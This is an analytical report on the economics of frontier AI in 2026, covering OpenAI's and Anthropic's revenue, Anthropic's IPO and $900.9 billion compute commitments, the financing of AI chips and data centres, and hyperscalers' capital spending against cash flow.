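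In its long-range plans, OpenAI assumes that growth will resume. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. Reaching that from $35 billion in 2026 would require average growth of 68% a year. Even then, the company would need a great deal of outside money. Sacra cites a *Financial Times* report from September 2026 that OpenAI projected a combined free cash flow of minus $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. It expected to use up $45 billion of that in 2026, which leaves an average of about $58 billion a year for the next four years. The record funding round of March 2026 would cover roughly two of those years.

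OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo in early December to plan projects around the next six months because "two years is an eternity in AI", according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). The company's contract with Oracle runs for about five years and its first contract with Amazon for seven.

### What user counts predicted

Between late 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's weekly users rose eightfold and its run-rate revenue rose about tenfold. Revenue per weekly user stayed between $20 and $25 a year, so a forecaster who knew only the future number of users could have predicted revenue quite well.

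In 2026 OpenAI's revenue stopped rising in step with its user numbers. From March to September users grew by a third, while annualized revenue doubled from $24 billion to about $50 billion. Revenue per weekly user rose from about $27 to $42. Businesses accounted for much of the difference, because they pay more as their programmers and agents do more work. Revenue then stopped growing for two months, even though the number of users had reached a record in September.

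Most users contribute little revenue directly. Creative Strategies' *OpenAI* calculates that about 5.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for a subscription, compared with roughly 44% of users at the music service Spotify. OpenAI has begun to earn money from the others through advertising, which Sacra estimates was bringing in $1 billion a year in August 2026, or about one dollar per user. Running models for customers cost OpenAI $8.4 billion in 2025, or 64% of revenue, though some of that was spent on serving paying customers.

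User counts are an even worse guide to how much compute a lab needs. According to Altman's figures, recorded in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025), ChatGPT's weekly users rose eightfold from 2023 to 2025, while the number of tokens that outside developers processed through OpenAI's models rose thirtyfold, from 200 million a minute to 6 billion. By March 2026, developers' use had reached 15 billion tokens a minute, two and a half times as many within six months, while the number of weekly users rose by an eighth.

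Brockman likewise told staff in his memo to judge projects by the revenue they would soon bring in. He described measures such as weekly users as proxies that "require a second step to turn into revenue". OpenAI still wants more users, but it is preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027, and investors would then see its quarterly sales.

Private investors had already become harder to persuade. In September 2026, the same month as the 1.2 billion figure, OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that by early November it had lowered the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and had secured about $11 billion. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company was still struggling to fill the round in early December. Investors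 complained about unclear accounts and how fast OpenAI was using up cash.

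## Anthropic: revenue growth and computing purchases

Anthropic had a much easier time with investors than OpenAI did. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. Buyers paid $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). American share indexes hit seven-month lows around the time of the debut, yet Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the $83 sale price, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

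The buyers got a stake in a company whose revenue had grown about eightyfold in 22 months. Anthropic had also promised to pay $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and the infrastructure around it.

### From $1 billion to $81 billion

Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew ninefold in 2025 and ninefold again in the first ten months of 2026. The table combines figures from You and Bye, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate.

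| Date | Run-rate revenue ($ billion) | Average growth per month since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 1 | – |
| End of 2025 | 9 | 20% |
| May 2026 | over 47 | 40% |
| End of July 2026 | 65 | 15% |
| 31 October 2026 | 81 | 8% |

Growth of 8% a month still multiplies revenue about 2.4-fold in a year. Growth was also uneven, with most of the last $16 billion coming in October.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the weak summer mainly on the competition. Users disliked several of Anthropic's new models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth. The October figure fits his forecast, but it covers only one month.

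Much of Anthropic's revenue growth came from existing customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. About 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over the previous 12 months.

The cost of serving these customers also fell sharply relative to revenue. According to Herrera and Kahn, revenue in the first half of 2026 was up 1,300% on a year earlier, but the cost of producing tokens for customers was up only 135%. Their figures imply that this cost fell from almost 90 cents per dollar of revenue to about 15 cents, which left a great deal of money for research.

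### What Anthropic spends on compute

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You (2026) in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

The next table compares the spending with booked revenue. Epoch AI estimated the 2025 figures using press reports from before the prospectus. The compute figure for the first half of 2026 comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

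| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 | 6.8 | $0.66 |
| First half of 2026 | 16.3 | 8.9 | $1.82 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | nearly 10 | about $1.70 |

The $8.9 billion is hard to reconcile with Herrera and Kahn's figures for the same six months, which total $12.1 billion. Their $9.7 billion for research may include costs other than compute, such as salaries. If so, research accounted for nearly three quarters of compute spending instead of four fifths.

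In early 2026 Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute spending. Spending caught up in the third quarter, when the company spent more on compute than in the previous two quarters combined. About half of the third-quarter spending, $5.0 billion, went to capacity rented at short notice. Anthropic told investors that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

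Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, partly because of the expensive rentals. The other main cause was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss does not show that customers cost more to serve than they pay.

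The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year is even less informative about the business. Mowshowitz explains that investors held notes that could convert into shares. As the shares rose in value, Anthropic had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss, although no money left the company.

### The $900.9 billion of commitments

Anthropic's reported commitments grew quickly while it was preparing to go public. In October, Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gave a lower total than Herrera and Kahn, who put it at as much as $750 billion, probably because they counted different agreements. Anthropic reported $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion eight days later. The yearly averages below are based on the timing given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

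| Period | Amount ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | about 449 | 30 |

The payments total about 11 times October's run rate, but those due in the next 12 months are a little below it. Annual payments are highest at the end of the decade. The average after 2030 is low because Anthropic has signed fewer contracts that far ahead, which doesn't mean that it plans to use less compute then.

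Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the suppliers from a draft of the prospectus. Anthropic had promised $111 billion to Google's cloud business, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft. Two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda, were due up to $86 billion. More than $160 billion was for TPUs, AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom supplies. Anthropic was still negotiating up to $150 billion of further deals. It also plans to set up its own data centres.

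Some of the contracts are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic owes a minimum sum even if it leaves the capacity idle. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It also expects its growth rate to decline and warned that it might have to cut token prices. To make its income more predictable, Anthropic offers business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they cannot cancel.

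Public shareholders who think Anthropic is buying too much computing can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders, and an independent trust elects most of the board. A fall in the share price would therefore affect Anthropic's computing purchases mainly by making it more expensive to raise money.

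### Buying too much or too little

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. He said that if it buys too little, it has to limit how much customers use its models and may lose them to a competitor, but if it buys too much, it may not earn enough to pay for the capacity.

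An example shows why the two mistakes are not equally costly. Suppose a lab has revenue of $10 billion this year and hopes for fivefold growth next year. It needs 60 cents of compute for each dollar of revenue, and it must order next year's compute now on take-or-pay terms. Its other costs will be $10 billion. The lab would order $30 billion of compute if it planned for fivefold growth and $18 billion if it planned for threefold growth.

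| Compute ordered | Demand grows threefold | Demand grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $10 billion loss | $10 billion profit |
| $18 billion | $2 billion profit | $2 billion profit, with $20 billion of demand unmet |

In the bottom right case, the lab could try to rent the missing capacity at short notice. If that costs 50% more than usual, the lab pays $18 billion for what would have cost $12 billion, meets all the demand and makes a $4 billion profit. On these numbers, the larger order is better on average only if the lab thinks fivefold growth is at least two-thirds likely.

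Overbuying is much more dangerous when the lab orders compute several years ahead on the same forecast. If it expects revenue to grow fivefold each year, from $10 billion to $250 billion in two years, it orders $150 billion of compute for the second year. But if revenue grows only threefold each year, it reaches $90 billion, which is $60 billion less than the compute bill.

The lab could rent out its spare capacity, perhaps to a rival. SpaceX, which owns xAI, already sells compute to Anthropic. But renting works best when other labs are short of chips, and the same disappointing demand might leave them with too many as well.

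The example also leaves out some of the disadvantages of buying computing cautiously. Customers who leave because of usage limits may not come back. A lab that uses scarce chips to serve customers also has fewer left for research, so its next model may be worse.

Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible, so it expects about a 90% chance of growing faster than planned. Its later purchases are consistent with this. Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025 and then moved to secure more as demand for its models grew. By the summer of 2026 it was renting $5.0 billion of compute a quarter at short notice. Anthropic doesn't say how much more this cost than long-term contracts, but assuming it paid 50% more, having too few of those contracts cost it about $1.7 billion that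 quarter, or a tenth of its revenue. That seems a reasonable cost for a company growing this fast to protect itself against buying too much compute.

A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic could meet its later commitments, large as they are, without rapid growth. Its costs in the third quarter, apart from compute and the donation charge, were about $5.5 billion, or $22 billion a year. If revenue stays at $81 billion a year until the end of 2030, subtracting those costs leaves $59 billion a year, or about $250 billion in all. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion before it went public, and the share sale added roughly $80 billion. The total is about $460 billion, slightly more than the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030.

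So Anthropic could probably keep its promises until 2031 without growing at all, provided it bought no other compute. It would then have almost nothing left for the next $449 billion. If revenue instead fell by a fifth and stayed there, the company would be about $60 billion short by the end of 2030. (The calculation ignores taxes and interest.)

Anthropic's position differs greatly from that of the railway companies of the 1840s because its shareholders have paid for their shares in full. The railway companies had to collect further instalments on their shares from shareholders who had already lost money.

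It is harder to say how much work the capacity will do. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. If chips keep improving in this way, Anthropic will be able to serve more customers than it expected with the capacity it has ordered. That would be very welcome if demand were growing, but otherwise it would add to the surplus.

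### Who lends the money and who guarantees it

Anthropic usually doesn't buy chips or buildings itself, so someone else has to raise the money first. In November 2025, when its annual revenue run rate was still below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of loans connected with these plans to see whether a shortage of finance was likely to limit compute. Lenders had agreed to much of the money early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so these loans are a better test of whether finance was scarce than a deal signed at the height of its success.

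The largest part is $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several banks. The borrower is a company that exists only for this deal. It buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt never greatly exceeds the value of the chips that secure it.

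If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the sale of the chips. It then covers most of what the better-protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Epoch AI divides the lenders into three groups:

| Group | Amount ($ billion) | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
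| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaulted while owing the full $34.5 billion and the chips sold for $15 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive that $15 billion and another $15 billion from Broadcom. The B lenders would get nothing. If the chips sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would get $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. Broadcom's losses therefore depend on the price of used AI chips, which would probably be low if Anthropic had failed because demand for AI had collapsed.

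The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats that amount as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the A2 lenders also get paid first.

The buildings have similar backing. Developers borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the space to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the loss. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% and promised to finish construction. Fluidstack signed a ten-year lease there. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its guarantee.

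In both cases, lenders supply most of the cash, Anthropic's future payments are supposed to repay them, and a supplier takes much of the risk that Anthropic won't pay. Lucent lent money directly to its telecoms customers, whereas Broadcom and Google don't have to provide any cash unless someone defaults. But Broadcom's maximum loss on this one deal is far more than Lucent had committed to all its customers in 2000.

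Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Anthropic didn't need to have the money itself, and lenders put up $4.5 billion with no guarantee from Broadcom. Anthropic's revenue then grew about fivefold by May, which should make later loans easier to get. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028 for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs.

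This is good evidence that lenders will finance a fast-growing lab when a strong supplier backs it, but weaker evidence that they will finance the next 20 gigawatts. Only 13% of the money for the chips came without a guarantee. If Broadcom promised $29 billion for every gigawatt, its guarantees for 20 gigawatts could reach $580 billion, less whatever the labs had already repaid, and lenders would eventually have to consider whether Broadcom could pay.

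Epoch AI published the study in August 2026, before AI shares fell. Anthropic's successful share sale in November supports the study's conclusion, but OpenAI struggled to raise a much smaller sum, so the conclusion may not hold for every lab.

### A lasting trend or a surge from coding agents

Lenders and suppliers care about both Anthropic's growth and demand for frontier AI as a whole. Anthropic took some of its business from OpenAI, so the two companies' combined revenue is a better measure of the whole market. You and Bye put their combined run rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. It grew 3.1 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. By August 2026 it was $105 billion, equivalent to growth of 7.5 times a year.

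Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If OpenAI had grown 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold in both years, combined growth would have risen from 4.5 times in 2025 to about 5.5 times in 2026. The remaining increase, to 7.5 times, looks like a real acceleration.

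Growth slowed in the autumn. At the end of October, Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion, of which OpenAI accounted for about $50 billion. The total was a quarter higher than three months earlier, equivalent to growth of about 2.4 times a year, slower than in 2024.

Anthropic and OpenAI book cloud sales differently, but this has little effect on these growth rates. If cloud companies kept a fifth of the price and the share of Anthropic's sales made through them doubled from 30% to 60%, tenfold growth under Anthropic's method would be about 9.4-fold under OpenAI's.

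The accounting matters more for deciding which company is ahead. OpenAI prepared a figure for September to be comparable with Anthropic's run rate. It was about $70 billion, almost the same as Anthropic's run rate at the end of that month.

You and Bye give a reason to think the surge in Anthropic's revenue growth may be temporary. Late in 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, coding agents became good enough for many more programmers to rely on, and Anthropic's revenue jumped. ChatGPT similarly increased OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, before growth slowed to threefold. Once most of the programmers who want coding agents have them, Anthropic's growth may slow too.

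The argument for a lasting trend is that many more such jumps may come. Agents might learn to handle large projects, or to do office work unrelated to programming. You and Bye distinguish between growth from better models and growth from more people adopting existing ones. Adoption usually slows after a few years, but if each improvement attracts new customers, revenue can keep growing rapidly as long as the models improve.

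Todd adds that revenue is harder to game than a benchmark, because customers have to pay. He thinks competition from open models tends to keep prices below what AI is worth to its users. That makes it less likely that customers are paying for hype, but we can't infer from this whether they will want nine times as much again next year.

A few slow months are weak evidence that the boom is ending. Early in 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's growth had slowed from tenfold a year to sevenfold since July 2025, and that both labs expected slower growth in 2026. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in one quarter.

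According to You and Bye, the labs' revenue would match the size of today's world economy in about six years if it tripled every year. They don't offer this as a forecast. Either growth will slow within that time, or AI will do a very large part of the world's work.

Anthropic doesn't need its revenue to triple every year to pay for the compute it has ordered. At the third quarter's ratio of revenue to compute spending, the average bill of $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030 would require revenue of about $200 billion a year. Revenue would reach that level after two years of 60% growth from October's run rate. That would be a sharp slowdown for Anthropic, but still very fast growth for a company of its size.

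Anthropic could miss that target even if the market as a whole kept growing. When a programmer switches from Claude to an OpenAI model, that model also needs chips to run, so the suppliers may lose little business overall. But Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments on the chips it no longer needed.

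## The large cloud companies: capital spending against returns

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay for computing over many years, but the cloud companies have to buy the chips and put up the buildings first. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720 to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, about five times as much as in 2022. All four are profitable, but in the third quarter of 2026 three of them spent more on property and equipment than their operations brought in.

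### Capital spending since 2022

The table shows capital spending in billions of dollars. The figures up to 2025 come from the companies' own reports, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected the plans for 2026.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 58 | 48 | 78 | 128 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
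| Microsoft | 28 | 41 | 76 | 118 | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 149 | 149 | 246 | 409 | over 640 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's and Meta's figures include finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Amazon's plan also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for about 65% of the company's capital spending in the third quarter.

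Total spending did not grow in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, because Amazon and Meta cut theirs. It then rose by about 65% in each of the next two years. If the companies carry out their plans, it will rise by almost 80% in 2026.

Published totals for 2026 differ widely because they cover different companies. The total used here covers the four in the table. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives $828 billion by adding SpaceX and taking the top of each company's range. FactSet (2026) adds Oracle instead of SpaceX but counts only cash payments, which gives a little over $690 billion for the companies' 2026 financial years. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports the highest figure, $957 billion, from the analysts TrendForce, who also count Oracle and four Chinese companies.

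Forecasters have repeatedly guessed too low. The average Wall Street forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026). In July FactSet expected the five hyperscalers' annual spending to pass $900 billion by fiscal 2028. By late October Fitzgerald thought four of them would probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

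Amazon said only that it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet said only that its spending would "increase significantly". *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives a figure of $300 billion for Alphabet in 2027, but this appears to be an outside estimate. Analysts expected the industry as a whole to spend $1.2 trillion that year (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

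### Why managers keep raising their plans

Cloud sales are growing faster. AWS revenue reached $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39.3% from a year earlier, its fastest growth in nearly five years (Amazon, 2026). Revenue from Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, grew 48% to $33.2 billion (Bishop, 2026), and Google Cloud's more than doubled to $30.7 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of 40% growth would take its annual revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion.

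The cloud businesses have also been very profitable so far. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the quarter, or 39 cents per dollar of sales, and Google Cloud made 36 cents. These margins will come under pressure as the equipment bought in 2026 starts to reduce profits.

Managers also say they are short of capacity. Jassy told investors that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that customers take the capacity almost as fast as Amazon can install it. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

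A shortage is good evidence that customers want more at current prices, but weaker evidence of the prices they will pay in 2029, when the data centres companies are now planning will be in full use and their competitors will have expanded too.

Managers fear losing customers to a rival. Bao (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports Jassy's argument that Amazon has to invest to stay in the lead. In a hypothetical market, two cloud companies each earn $20 billion a year if neither expands. If only one expands, it earns $25 billion and the other earns $5 billion. If both expand, each earns $10 billion. Each company earns more by expanding, whatever the other does, so both expand and earn half of what they would have earned if neither had. Nobody knows how closely this describes the real cloud market, where total demand is also growing.

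Unlike the other companies, Meta has no large cloud business. It mostly uses its computing capacity to choose posts and advertisements and to run its own AI, Muse. Meta told investors that Muse needs a lot of compute, and that it expects to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. When analysts asked in April about the return on this spending, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a very technical question". In July the press reported that Meta planned to rent out spare capacity. FactSet took this as a sign that Meta would need less capacity than it was building, although other companies were eager to rent.

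### How much of the backlog comes from two customers

Cloud companies point to their order backlogs as evidence that demand will last. At the end of September 2026, AWS had a backlog of $578 billion, at least double the figure a year earlier. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports a commercial backlog of $677 billion, up 73%.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for a large share of both. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts the signed contracts for AI computing that AIStockWire could find. OpenAI had promised to spend $730 billion, Anthropic $672 billion, and Microsoft, the next largest buyer, $71 billion. The 89% refers only to these contracts, while cloud backlogs also include ordinary business such as data storage and office software.

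The next table shows the two labs' estimated share of each backlog. Anthropic's minimum payments come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | OpenAI contracts ($ billion) | Anthropic contracts ($ billion) | Total backlog ($ billion) | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 138 | 110 | 578 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 250 | 45 | 677 | 44% |

The true shares may be somewhat lower, because these figures count the contracts at their full original value, including the part the suppliers have already delivered. Oracle depends even more on one customer. AIStockWire lists about $300 billion of AI contracts for Oracle, all from OpenAI.

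The labs account for even more of the growth in Microsoft's backlog, which rose 73% to $677 billion, an increase of about $286 billion from about $391 billion a year earlier. OpenAI signed its $250 billion contract in October 2025, just after the earlier date. Without that contract, the backlog might have grown by only about a tenth. The Chinese financial site Gelonghui (2026) reports that Microsoft's new commercial orders in the quarter to September 2026 fell 12% by value from a year earlier, because a large Azure order had raised the earlier figure.

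Some of these contracts are more secure than others. AIStockWire classifies about $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, though Anthropic can leave its deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the terms. Anthropic also pays only as its suppliers deliver the capacity. OpenAI has not published the cancellation terms for most of its contracts.

The cloud companies sign long-term contracts of their own to build that capacity. At the end of September Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases, and another $152 billion for leases that had not yet begun and similar obligations. Together these equal about twice its annual revenue. Alphabet is in a much safer position than Anthropic, whose commitments are about 11 times its annual revenue. But Alphabet too would find it hard to stop spending quickly.

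### What $100 billion of equipment has to earn

Whether this spending pays off depends heavily on how long the chips remain useful. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of AI equipment and wants an 8% return. The equal yearly payment that recovers the cost and provides the return is

$$A = C \times \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

where $C$ is the cost of the equipment, $r$ the required return and $n$ the number of years it lasts.

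Running costs would add about $10 billion a year. The $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's chips paid for a little over a gigawatt, so $100 billion would buy roughly three gigawatts. Electricity for that much capacity would cost about $2 billion a year, assuming a price of $80 per megawatt-hour. Buildings would cost about $3 billion a year if developers borrowed as much per gigawatt as they did for Anthropic's and repaid it over 20 years at 8% interest. The remaining $5 billion, for staff, repairs and network connections, is a guess.

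| Useful life | Cost of equipment, with 8% return ($ billion a year) | Running costs ($ billion a year) | Revenue needed ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 38.8 | 10 | 48.8 |
| Five years | 25.0 | 10 | 35.0 |
| Six years | 21.6 | 10 | 31.6 |

(The five-year figure is lower than the $38 billion in the earlier example, which charged 8% on the full purchase price every year. Here the owner earns a return only on money it has not yet recovered.)

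Shortening the hardware's useful life from six years to five adds little to the annual cost, but shortening it from five to three adds 40%. Electricity matters little by comparison, since doubling its price would add only about $2 billion a year.

The table also assumes that the owner can charge the same rent throughout. But new chips offer roughly 30% more computing per dollar each year, and customers may demand that rents on old chips fall to match. If rents do fall that fast, equipment that lasts five years has to earn about $53 billion in its first year, because it will earn only $19 billion in its fifth. In that case, an owner who opens a data centre a year late loses the year in which the equipment would have earned the most.

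Alphabet's results give a rough idea of what such spending earns. In the four quarters to September 2026, its capital spending was $160 billion, while Google Cloud's annualised revenue rose by at least $61 billion. That is about 38 cents of new annual revenue per dollar invested, slightly more than the 35 cents in the five-year case. Some of the new equipment serves Google's search engine or is not yet running, which makes the return look too low. But Google Cloud also sells complete systems built around its TPU chips, which makes the return look too high because this revenue did not come from Alphabet's own data centres.

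An asset's useful life determines its depreciation, the share of its cost deducted from each year's profit. Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally last six years and made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. At that proportion, around $130 billion of its planned $200 billion for 2026 would go on such equipment, adding nearly $22 billion a year to depreciation. Depreciating the same equipment over four years would add about $33 billion a year. For that one year's purchases, the difference is about 7% of Alphabet's current operating profit.

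The investor Michael Burry argues that companies assume useful lives for their chips that are too long. FactSet calculates that lives of three to four years, instead of the usual five to six, would mean much higher depreciation. For now, it thinks the market supports the longer lives, because rental and resale prices have held up well even for Nvidia chips released three to six years ago. But those prices come from a time of shortage, when customers who can't get new chips pay well for old ones, and they could drop quickly if supply caught up.

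Short-lived equipment also takes a growing share of capital spending. FactSet expects processors and servers to make up about 60% of capital spending on data centres in 2026, up from 43% in 2022. At Microsoft, about 75% of capital spending in the third quarter went on short-lived assets. The companies will have to replace this equipment within a few years to keep the capacity they have.

### David Cahn's $1.5 trillion question

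The best-known version of the payback calculation is by the venture capitalist David Cahn, who has updated it for almost three years. In *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026), he starts with Nvidia's expected data-centre revenue for the fourth quarter, annualised. He doubles it because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre, then doubles it again so that the cloud company and the AI company using its chips can together earn a 50% margin. The last column below divides his totals by four.

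| Date | Revenue required ($ billion) | Nvidia sales this implies ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 200 | 50 |
| June 2024 | 600 | 150 |
| June 2025 | 840 | 210 |
| July 2026 | 1,500 | 375 |

Each total is the revenue that one year's investment has to bring in over its whole life, not in a single year. Spread over five years, $1.5 trillion is $300 billion a year. Cahn estimates that all investment since ChatGPT's release has to bring in roughly $3 trillion.

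Cahn's total grows whenever companies spend more, so a higher total doesn't mean that the gap between spending and revenue is getting worse. At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined run-rate revenue of $2.1 billion, about 1% of his first total. In August 2026 they had $105 billion, about 7% of his latest one. Revenue is still far too low to pay for the investment, but it is catching up quickly.

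Comparing the sum with the labs' revenue alone also makes the cloud companies' spending look less worthwhile than it is. Meta and Google use many of their chips to improve advertising and search, and the resulting revenue isn't counted as AI revenue. Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, so companies can spread their cost over later generations of equipment.

Other flaws make Cahn's figure too low. He expects the version based on Nvidia's sales to increasingly understate the cost, since companies also buy Google's TPUs and other specialised chips, and memory has become much more expensive. As a check, he doubles the forecast of about $750 billion for hyperscalers' data-centre spending in 2026, which also gives $1.5 trillion. Neither version accounts for the delay before revenue arrives. A dollar received in five years is worth only 68 cents today to an investor who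 wants 8% a year.

Cahn no longer doubts that AI can earn large sums, and he is impressed by Anthropic's growth. But he thinks justifying the spending will take another advance as important as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Investors can't use his calculation to predict whether that will happen, but it does show how much revenue they are already counting on.

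### When spending overtook cash flow

Epoch AI fitted steady growth rates to the five hyperscalers' cash capital spending and operating cash flow, using quarterly filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending grew about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, grew about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

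Once capital spending overtakes cash flow, the gap widens fast. If both were $100 billion, a year later spending would be $170 billion and cash flow $123 billion, so the companies would have to find $47 billion elsewhere. Epoch AI presents this as a simple extension of past trends. Starting the cash-flow trend at an earlier date, or adjusting for seasonality, shifts the date when spending overtakes cash flow by about three months in either direction.

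The forecast for the group was close, but Alphabet and Meta reached the crossing earlier than their own trends suggested.

| Company | When spending would pass cash flow on Epoch AI's trend | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already passed | Spending was 174% of operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | Free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the year to September 2026 |
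| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and minus $9.1 billion in the third |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Free cash flow was still positive in the third quarter of 2026 |

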